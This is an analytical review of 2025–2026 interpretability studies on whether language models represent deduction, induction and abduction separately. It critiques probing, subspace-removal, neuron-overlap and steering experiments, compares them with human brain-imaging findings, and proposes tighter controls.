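In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) used a crossed design with 18 "reasoning concepts", including modus ponens, greatest common divisors and mental rotation. They wrote three examples of each concept in each of six forms: English, Chinese, French, Python code, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps. This gave 324 texts. Modus ponens, for instance, is an argument about rain and wet ground in English, a function that returns q if p is true in Python, and P → Q, P ⊢ Q in notation.

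Yuan and Su trained a probe on the 54 texts in one form to identify the concept from the last token's hidden state, then tested it on the 54 texts in another form. They averaged the accuracy over pairs of forms and repeated the test inside a ten-dimensional subspace. Random guessing would be right 5.6 per cent of the time.

| Model | All dimensions | 10-dimensional subspace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 32.7% | 52.8% |
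| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.8% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 68.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.3% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 71.9% |

They found the subspace by averaging each concept's hidden states over all its forms and examples, then taking the ten directions in which the 18 averages varied most. Averaging removes much of the effect of form because every concept appears in every form. Suppose modus ponens is at (0, 1) in English and (8, 1) in Python, while greatest common divisors are at (0, 3) and (8, 3). The concepts' averages are (4, 1) and (4, 3), which differ only in the second number. The same calculation would not help with LogiQA, ARC and αNLI, because each type of reasoning has its own dataset.

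The accuracy in the table is well above chance, but two features of the test probably raise it. First, the same examples appear in both the training form and the test form. If an English text is about the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, the Python version contains the same numbers, and a probe could use them to identify the concept. Training on two examples of each concept and testing on the third in a new form would prevent this. Second, Yuan and Su used texts in the test form to construct the ten-dimensional subspace, which gives it a further advantage.

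Yuan and Su also left some concepts out when they built the subspace. With nine left out, probes identified those concepts with 36 per cent accuracy in Mistral-7B and 33 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Yuan and Su compare these results with 5.6 per cent, the chance level for 18 options. If the probe had to choose only among the concepts left out, chance would be 11 per cent for nine concepts and 33 per cent for three. The accuracy of 38 to 45 per cent with three left out would then be only modestly above chance.

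Form had a much larger effect on the hidden states than concept. Yuan and Su measured how different the hidden states were for every pair of texts, then correlated these differences with whether the two texts shared a form or a concept. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.53 for form but only 0.10 to 0.20 for concept. Inside the ten-dimensional subspace, the correlation was stronger for concept (0.32 to 0.37) than for form (at most 0.12). A probe trained on data in which form and label coincide can therefore use form as a strong signal. That fits Sahoo and colleagues' explanation for their perfect score, but doesn't prove it.

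### Did the shared subspace affect the output?

Yuan and Su argue that the shared subspace has a causal role. They replaced the part of a text's hidden state inside the subspace with the same part from another form of that concept. On average, 90 to 96 per cent of the model's ten most probable next tokens stayed the same. Replacing the part along the ten directions of greatest overall variation preserved 60 to 74 per cent, and replacing the whole hidden state preserved 44 to 56 per cent.

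But an intervention that did nothing would preserve 100 per cent, and replacing ten random directions preserved about 99 per cent. The high figure for the subspace means either that its contents are compatible across forms or that they have little influence on the next token. Researchers could test which is true by transplanting the subspace from a different concept and checking whether the output changes to match. When Yuan and Su removed the subspace, the models' predictions changed somewhat, but removing five directions associated with form changed them more in every model.

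The texts are also unsuitable for testing whether the model uses the subspace to reason. Each one already states its conclusion, so the next token comes after the reasoning is over.

The 18 concepts all appear to be deductive in the textbook sense. For example, the price of seven items follows from the price of three, and whether A causes B follows from a diagram that already gives the causes. The study separates concept from form but not from topic, since questions about common divisors are always about numbers and questions about mental rotation are always about shapes. It provides evidence that models represent some content similarly across languages and notations, but it does not show that this content is a type of reasoning.

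### The same proof about weather and finance

*The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated logic from topic by having GPT-5 write 30 logical skeletons of 8 to 16 steps each, then rewrite every skeleton for 20 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. One skeleton begins with "A implies B" and "B implies C". In the weather version, converging moisture leads to thunderclouds, which lead to heavy rain. In the finance version, a firm that earns enough to cover its interest counts as able to pay, so the bank approves a loan.

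A model read each proof one step at a time. Zhou and colleagues averaged the last-layer hidden states over the tokens of each step, which gave one point per step, y₁, y₂ and so on. They treated these points as a path and compared three of its properties:

- **Position** is the point yₜ itself.
- **Velocity** is the change from one step to the next, yₜ₊₁ − yₜ.
- **Curvature** is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle through three consecutive points. If the path turns by an angle θ at the middle point, this equals 2 sin θ / ‖yₜ₊₁ − yₜ₋₁‖.

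For example, a path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1) turns by 90 degrees, and its end points are √2 apart, so its curvature is 2/√2, or about 1.41.

The table gives the average similarity between proofs in Qwen3-0.6B, measured by cosine for position and velocity and by correlation for curvature. For the last column, the researchers put the steps in random order.

| Property | Same skeleton | Same topic | Same language | Same skeleton, shuffled |
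|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Position depends mainly on language. Sharing a topic makes positions only slightly more similar than sharing a skeleton does. Velocity follows the skeleton, and curvature follows it much more clearly. Results were similar in five other models, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

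The pattern can reverse because subtracting each step's position from the next removes anything that stays constant throughout a proof, such as its language or general topic. Suppose the weather proof passes through (10, 1), (10, 3) and (10, 2), and the finance proof through (−4, 1), (−4, 3) and (−4, 2). The two proofs' positions are far apart, but both paths move by (0, 2) and then (0, −1).

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models have internalised logical structure, but a simpler explanation is that the paths follow the form of the sentences. GPT-5 was instructed to keep every step in its place, so all versions of a skeleton have the same sequence of sentence types. The weather and finance proofs both start with two "if ... then" sentences, followed by a general rule, two plain facts, and conclusions that cite earlier steps by number. A model that responded only to the change from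 a conditional sentence to a plain statement would produce similar velocities in both proofs. Shuffling the steps cannot rule this out, because it disrupts both the logic and the order of sentence types.

A stronger test would compare arguments with the same sentence types but different logic. The deduction and the abduction in the beans example are such a pair, since both state a general rule, then a fact about some beans, then a conclusion about those beans. If their paths still differed consistently across topics and languages, sentence type could not be the reason, and the difference would be between two of the classical types.

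The dataset currently contains only deductive skeletons, and the models read the proofs without writing them. The study is relevant to the three types of reasoning mainly for its method. Sahoo and colleagues examined a single position at the end of each prompt, and Wang and Lei averaged positions over a whole answer. Both methods could miss the type of reasoning if it appears in how the hidden state moves between steps.

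### Comparisons that include more than one type

Some studies match problems across types of reasoning, but most measure only the models' answers. Abe and colleagues matched abductive with deductive syllogisms. *MatheMagic* (2025) matches deduction with induction by changing the rules of arithmetic. In the deductive version the prompt states the new rule, and in the inductive version the model has to infer it from examples. GPT-4o-mini answered 71.4 per cent of questions correctly when it had the rule and no examples, but 47.3 per cent when it had 512 examples and no rule. GPT-5 did slightly better with 512 examples (87.7 per cent) than with the rule alone (83.7 per cent).

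These questions would suit a study of hidden states, because the deductive prompt can use the same examples as the inductive one and add only the rule. Researchers would still have to test the probe on a wording of the rule not used in training.

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) comes closer to an internal comparison. The study gave models the same tasks through instructions or worked examples and identified the attention heads that mattered most in each case. The two sets of heads partly overlapped. Heads identified with instructions were more useful when the model learned a task from examples than heads identified with examples were when it followed instructions. This suggests that being told a rule and inferring one involve partly separate components. But an instruction also looks different from a list of examples, and understanding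 an instruction is not the same as deducing something from it.

*LogiDynamics* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) covered all three types of reasoning and varied the answer format, the difficulty and whether problems used text, images or symbols. It compared induction with a combination of abduction and deduction, and which approach worked better changed with the answer format. Because abduction and deduction were combined, the results do not separate the three types, and the study measured performance rather than hidden states.

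Even for task performance, Salimi and colleagues found a lack of controlled experiments that test the same models on all three types of reasoning under consistent conditions. No study appears to have presented deduction, induction and abduction each in the same set of formats and then examined the models' hidden states.

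## Does deduction have its own machinery inside the model?

If a model has components that it uses only for deduction, removing them should ruin its deductions and leave its other abilities intact. In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) removed two dimensions from the hidden states of Qwen3-8B and one from those of Gemma-4-12B. Both models' accuracy on simple logical arguments fell from almost perfect to chance, but they still answered factual questions and multiplied about as well as before. Whether these dimensions are machinery specific to deduction depends on what information they carry and whether the models also need them for induction and abduction.

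### Searching for the smallest sufficient subspace

The method looks for a small set of directions that is enough for a task on its own. Kean and Boix-Adsera pick a layer and a number of directions, k, and replace every token's hidden state h as follows:

h → μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

Here μ is the average hidden state over a neutral collection of text, and U is a table whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. The formula keeps the part of h − μ that lies along those directions and resets everything else to the average. Suppose hidden states have only two numbers, μ is (1, 1), and U contains the single direction (1, 0). A hidden state of (4, 5) then becomes (4, 1). The later layers run as usual on the altered states.

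To find U, the researchers train it to keep the model's answers the same. They minimise the average of

KL(p ‖ p_U)

where p is the unmodified model's probability distribution for the next token at the end of the prompt, and p_U is the distribution after the replacement. KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If the unmodified model gives "1" a probability of 0.99 and "2" a probability of 0.01, a modified model that gives each 0.5 has a divergence of about 0.64. One that gives 0.98 and 0.02 has a divergence of about 0.003. Correct answers play no part in the training, so the search tries to preserve the model's mistakes too.

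The search can miss a smaller subspace that would also work, so the smallest k it finds is an upper bound on the dimension needed. In Qwen3-8B, the search often got stuck at layers 6 to 14, apparently because one coordinate carries 99.98 per cent of the hidden states' variance from layer 6 onwards. Forcing the subspace to include that coordinate and one other from the start solved the problem at layer 6. But in late layers, the successful subspaces overlapped with high-variance coordinates no more than chance would predict. The directions in which hidden states vary most may therefore have little to do with the answer.

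### Valid and invalid arguments with the same words

Each test item has a rule, a fact and a conclusion. The model answers 1 if the conclusion necessarily follows and 2 if it doesn't. The rule "If the desk is cool, then it is pink" gives four forms of argument:

| Form | Fact | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The desk is cool | The desk is pink | Yes |
| Denying the antecedent | The desk is not cool | The desk is not pink | No |
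| Affirming the consequent | The desk is pink | The desk is cool | No |
| Modus tollens | The desk is not pink | The desk is not cool | Yes |

Kean and Boix-Adsera also wrote each form with a negated rule ("then it is not pink"), making eight forms in total. They combined every form with 48 sets of content, 14 ways of wording the argument and two vocabularies, one of real words and one of nonwords, which gave 8 × 48 × 14 × 2 = 10,752 arguments. They removed 32 in which a noun and a verb shared a stem, leaving 10,720.

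This design avoids most of the confounds in the Qwen3-14B study. Modus ponens and affirming the consequent use the same two statements about the desk in opposite orders, so a classifier that only counts words could barely tell them apart. Neither whether the fact is affirmative or negative nor which half of the rule it concerns predicts validity on its own. An argument is valid only if the fact affirms the "if" part or denies the "then" part, so the model has to combine both pieces of information.

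The researchers trained U on arguments that used real words and 11 of the 14 wordings. They then tested it on three sets of 256 arguments: one with new content, one with nonwords, and one in the three remaining wordings, such as "the set of trains is a subset of the set of bolts".

### Removing the subspace

The models still judged 96 to 99 per cent of the arguments correctly on all three test sets when everything was reset to the average except two directions at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B and one direction at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B.

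Kean and Boix-Adsera then did the reverse and reset only the part of each hidden state inside the subspace, so that (4, 5) in the earlier example becomes (1, 5). Average accuracy fell from between 97 and 99 per cent to 50 or 51 per cent, and guessing gives 50 per cent. The models could still recall words from a list, answer general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark, name the ink colour of a printed colour word and multiply single digits. Their predictions for Wikipedia text also stayed close to normal.

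When the researchers kept only the subspace, accuracy on these control tasks fell to chance or below. This drop is not very informative, because two directions out of 4,096, trained to preserve one task, are very unlikely to contain the information a model needs to remember a list of words. Removing the subspace gives better evidence, since removing one or two directions out of thousands would normally change little.

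### Was it only the choice between "1" and "2"?

Most of the control tasks also use 1 and 2 as answers. If the subspace had carried only the choice between writing "1" and "2", removing it would have damaged those tasks too.

As a further check, the researchers gave the models the same two-option MMLU questions with the labels 1 and 2 and with the labels A and B. Before any intervention, the labels made almost no difference, with Qwen3-8B scoring 80.5 per cent with digits and 79.9 per cent with letters. At the last layer tested in Qwen3-8B, removing that layer's logic subspace lowered the score with digits to zero but didn't affect the score with letters. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the model may have stopped writing either digit. The late subspace evidently carries the answer and isn't specific to logic. Gemma showed the same pattern more weakly.

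Removing the subspaces at layers 21 and 22, by contrast, left MMLU scores largely intact. The choice of layer therefore matters, because a researcher who looked only at the end of Qwen3-8B could have mistaken the output channel for a logic module.

### A verdict or the reasoning behind it

Kean and Boix-Adsera describe their results as evidence for a "core machinery for logic". But the layers before the intervention run normally, so the model may already have classified the argument before the researchers remove anything. Deleting that classification at layer 22 would reduce accuracy to chance regardless of how the model had computed it.

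Several details fit this reading. In Gemma, the retained subspace keeps one number per token, which leaves little room to represent a rule, a fact and a conclusion. The number of directions needed also falls with depth, as expected if early layers represent the parts of the argument and later layers represent only the result. Linear probes could detect validity almost perfectly by layer 21 in Qwen and layer 24 in Gemma, close to the layers where the small subspaces appeared. When the researchers plotted Qwen's hidden states in its two-dimensional subspace, a straight line could separate the valid arguments from the invalid ones.

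In Gemma's plot, the hidden states formed clusters that matched the four forms of argument, so they carried more information than whether an argument was valid. Copying the subspace's contents from a run on a valid argument into a run on an invalid one would help show whether the subspace holds a verdict on validity. It probably does if the answer always changes to "valid", whatever the two arguments are about.

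Even if the subspace held only a verdict, it would be specific to logic in one sense, because the models don't need it to answer factual questions. But the same may be true of every judgement a model makes. If the search also found a two-dimensional subspace for word recall at layer 22, and removing it didn't impair logic, then having its own directions wouldn't distinguish logic from word recall. Kean and Boix-Adsera propose extending the search to other tasks, which would provide this comparison.

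### Longer deductions, matrices and abduction

One of the other control tests, a version of the PrOntoQA benchmark, asks for deductions of up to three steps about invented categories. For example, if all blints are snicks and Hannah is a blint, is Hannah a snick? On this test, unlike the other controls, both removing the subspace and keeping only the subspace affected performance. Longer deductions therefore seem to depend partly on the subspace but also to need other directions. The model may use the subspace to judge single inferences, and a longer deduction would combine those judgements with something that keeps track of the steps.

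The evidence on this point is weaker for Qwen, which answered only 73.6 per cent of these questions correctly before any intervention, compared with 98.9 per cent for Gemma. In an earlier version of the test, every question with the answer "false" named a category missing from the premises. Qwen scored 99.8 per cent on that version, but a program that only checked whether the category appeared in the premises would have scored 100 per cent.

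The factual control, MMLU, could also help test whether the subspace serves deduction in general. Its score averages 59 sets of questions, three of which test logic: formal logic, logical fallacies and LogiQA, the benchmark that Sahoo and colleagues used for deduction. If accuracy on all three fell from 80 to 50 per cent and nothing else changed, the average would fall by only 1.5 points, so separate scores for these sets would be much more useful.

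The study's closest test of induction is a puzzle in the style of Raven's matrices, a common intelligence test. The model sees a grid of digits with one cell missing and picks the missing digit from two options. For example, the grid might have a row of 1s, a row of 0s and a row that starts 4, 4. The solver has to find a rule from examples and then apply it, so the puzzle mixes induction with deduction. Qwen got 54.0 per cent right before any intervention, which is close to chance, so Kean and Boix-Adsera rightly treat its results as uninterpretable. Gemma got 69.2 per cent, so its score has some room to fall. At best, the study can show whether the removal lowers one model's performance on this one puzzle.

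The study has no abduction task, but a quarter of its arguments have the form of an abduction. Affirming the consequent infers a case from a rule and a result, as when someone sees white beans on a table and infers that they came from the bag of white beans. It counts as an error here because the task is to judge whether the conclusion must follow. If the task were to judge whether the conclusion would explain the fact, the same sentences would test abduction. Gemma's separate clusters for modus ponens and affirming the consequent distinguish the form of a deduction from the form of an abduction when the words are the same. But the task was to judge validity in both cases, so the clusters do not show that Gemma reasons abductively when it processes affirming the consequent.

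### Which neurons do logic tasks share?

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for specialised neurons, the individual units inside each layer, in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each question came with a slightly altered version that had a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers scored every neuron by

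(z − z′) × g

where z is the neuron's activation on the original question, z′ is its activation on the altered one, and g measures how strongly the model's preference for the right answer responds to that neuron. A neuron with activations of 3 and 1 and a g of 0.5 scores 1. A neuron that behaves the same way on both questions scores zero, however much the answer depends on it.

The researchers compared the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task. They measured overlap as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. It averaged 14.2 per cent for two formal tasks and 3.1 per cent for a formal task and a task from another domain. If the sets are equal in size, two formal tasks share about a quarter of their top neurons, while a formal task and one from another domain share about 6 per cent. Two random sets would share about 0.1 per cent, so even tasks from different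 domains share far more neurons than expected by chance.

Han and colleagues then took one task's top neurons and, while the model did a second task, replaced their activations with values from the altered version of that task. Accuracy on the second task fell by 32 points on average when both tasks were formal, and by 3 when the first was formal and the second came from another domain. These replacements push the model towards a wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, setting the neurons to their average values instead lowered accuracy within the formal domain by only 8 points, so the model could often answer correctly without them.

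The separation between domains is unlikely to come only from shared vocabulary. Measures of how similar the prompts were in wording or meaning recovered the four domains much less accurately than the neurons did. GPT-2, a small, old model that fails the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. However, these checks do not control for the type of answer. Many arithmetic and code tasks end in a number, and many social tasks end in an emotion. The researchers scored neurons at the last token before the answer, so some of the overlap could come from neurons that help produce a certain kind of answer.

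The formal domain contains nine arithmetic tasks, seven on code and simple algorithms, and four on logic, all of them deductive. The task closest to induction is to find the missing number in a sequence such as 9, ?, 2, 1, 0, 0, where each number is half the one before, rounded down. Only four of the 190 pairs of tasks combine this task with a logic task. The average overlap of 14.2 per cent is therefore almost no evidence about whether deduction and induction share neurons.

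In three of the four logic tasks, the altered version keeps the premises and changes the question from "Which is right?" to "Which is wrong?" A neuron that tracks which conclusion follows would activate about equally in both versions, so its score would be close to zero. For these tasks, the method is better suited to finding neurons that respond to the words "right" and "wrong", or that select between the two options, than neurons that carry out the deduction. Changing a premise so that a different conclusion follows would fix this.

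The battery includes abduction under another name. In one social task, the model reads that Ali goes to the gym every day and has to infer what Ali wants. The answer, to exercise, is a goal that would explain the behaviour. Low overlap between the neurons used for this task and those used for the syllogisms could equally reflect a split between abduction and deduction or one between people and symbols. Researchers could distinguish these by adding deductions about people's goals and abductions about numbers, then checking whether the neurons group by subject or by type of reasoning.

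### Deduction and induction in the human brain

Both studies use the human brain as a precedent. The brain evidence includes separate results for deduction and induction, but it is mixed.

Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, scanned people doing inductive and deductive tasks. For induction, participants saw lists of digits turn into other lists, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to work out the rule. In the comparison condition, they already knew the rule and only applied it. For deduction, they judged arguments in the form of modus tollens, with the easier modus ponens as the comparison.

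Working out rules activated the Multiple Demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that respond to many kinds of difficult tasks. Harder deductions did not activate that network any more than easier ones, but did activate other frontal and parietal areas. Neither task relied on the brain's language areas. Two patients with severe damage to those areas could hardly understand grammar, yet solved 19 of 25 and 39 of 40 rule-finding problems.

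The same group also separated deduction from induction in an earlier report, *Deductive and Inductive Processing Dissociate in the Human Brain* (Kean, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2024). They scanned 16 people and found two areas in the left frontal lobe that responded to difficult deductions, but only weakly to induction and not to a spatial memory task.

But the brain network that Kean and Boix-Adsera cite as their precedent responds robustly to both deduction and induction. *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning* (2025) describes it as a set of frontal areas, distinct from the Multiple Demand network, that also respond robustly to matrix puzzles, multiplication and division. If the subspace in Qwen and Gemma were this network's counterpart, removing it should probably have harmed multiplication. It didn't, although the models may have memorized single-digit products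 such as 4 × 9. An older brain-scanning study by another group, Goel and Dolan's *Differential involvement of left prefrontal cortex in inductive and deductive reasoning* (2004), also found largely shared activity, with one left frontal area more involved in deduction.

The scans have the same weakness as the probe on Qwen3-14B, because the inductive problems used lists of digits and the deductive ones used sentences. Kean and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in brain activity could come from the problems' content as well as from the mental operations. Their comparisons also subtract different things. The deductive one compares modus ponens with modus tollens, so an area equally active during both would not show up, even if every deduction depended on it.

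In the neuron study, Han and colleagues grouped logic with arithmetic and code because they expected all three to use the Multiple Demand network, but in the 2026 human brain scans, harder deductions didn't engage it. If language models do group the three, they differ from the brain in this respect.

### When validity and plausibility share a direction

If a model had separate machinery for deduction, its judgment of whether an argument is valid should not depend on whether the conclusion is plausible. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested this with 1,280 syllogisms. They call a conclusion plausible if it is true in the real world. In one syllogism, the premises are that all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, and the conclusion is that some dogs are cats. That conclusion is false, but it follows from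 the premises.

When Qwen3-14B answered without writing out its reasoning, its accuracy was as follows:

| Argument | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 97.3% | 60.9% |
| Invalid | 90.8% | 97.1% |

Bertolazzi and colleagues measure this bias, which they call the "content effect", by averaging two differences in accuracy. Plausibility raises accuracy on valid arguments by 36.4 points, and implausibility raises it on invalid ones by about 6.2, so the content effect is about 21 points. It was about 35 points in Qwen2.5-32B. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, it fell to about 1 point in the first model and 10 points in Qwen2.5-32B.

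The researchers then computed a validity direction, the average hidden state when the model answers "valid" minus the average when it answers "invalid". They computed a plausibility direction in the same way from a task of labeling single statements true or false. In the late layers where these directions controlled the answers, their cosine similarity was 0.48 to 0.64 in the two Qwen models. The validity direction's cosine similarity was between −0.17 and 0.13 with directions from two other classification tasks, one about harmful requests and the other about which of two categories contains the other.

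Steering confirmed that the overlap affects the answers. In some late layers, adding or subtracting the plausibility direction changed most of the models' judgements of validity, and doing the same with the validity direction changed judgements of truth. Across models and prompts, the content effect also tended to be larger when the cosine was higher.

Part of the overlap could be a general direction for agreement, since "valid" and "true" are both ways of saying yes. The two comparison tasks don't rule this out, because "harmless" and the category labels don't express agreement. A task such as judging whether a word is spelled correctly would be a better control. The link with the content effect suggests that agreement doesn't explain all of the overlap, because a model could have a general direction for agreement without being misled by the truth of a conclusion.

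At first sight this conflicts with the removal experiment, in which models lost the ability to judge validity but still answered factual questions. The two results are compatible, though. Suppose the validity direction and the truth direction have a cosine of 0.5. Removing the validity direction leaves a truth signal of length

√(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.87

times the original, which could easily be enough to answer MMLU questions. Kean and Boix-Adsera's arguments about pink desks and nonwords also give the model little reason to believe or disbelieve a conclusion, so they wouldn't reveal this kind of interference.

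The overlap between validity and plausibility matters here because induction and abduction depend on plausibility, while deductive validity does not. If a model partly uses one signal for both, a probe trained to detect deduction may respond to how believable the conclusions are, especially if most of the deductive questions have true conclusions. In this study, however, plausibility means the truth of a single statement, not the strength of an inductive argument or the quality of an explanation. The result therefore shows that belief interferes with deduction, but not that induction or abduction does.

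Bertolazzi and colleagues reduced the interference. They subtracted the average hidden state in the truth task from the average in the validity task, and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's hidden state while it judged arguments. At the best layer, this lowered the content effect from about 21 points to 4 in Qwen3-14B, and from 35 to 7 in Qwen2.5-32B. The models therefore had usable information about validity that belief partly overrode.

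### Do differences in accuracy reveal separate abilities?

Test scores might also show whether the types of reasoning depend on different abilities. Salimi and colleagues pooled results from three studies that tested language models on more than one type. The median accuracy was 80.0 per cent for deduction, 42.5 per cent for abduction and 28.8 per cent for induction. When they paired results for the same model and method, most pairs showed high accuracy on deduction but less than 50 per cent on abduction. They say this is consistent with abduction needing different capabilities, such as coming up with hypotheses.

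But the ranking depends heavily on the questions. Qwen3-14B did worst on deduction in the study by Sahoo and colleagues, where the abductive questions gave the model two explanations to choose from. Abduction can be much harder when the model has to write its own explanation.

A gap in accuracy would not imply separate mechanisms even if the tests were better matched, because one mechanism can succeed on easy problems and fail on hard ones. For example, Qwen3-8B gets nearly every one-digit multiplication right but only half of the two-digit ones, and this doesn't show that they are two types of reasoning.

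Difficulty can distort removal experiments in the same way. Suppose deduction and induction use the same directions, but the inductive questions are easy enough to answer with a weakened signal. Removing part of the signal would then ruin deduction but not induction, as if deduction had its own machinery. A second subspace whose removal ruins induction but not deduction would count against this explanation, because the inductive questions can't be both easier and harder than the deductive ones.
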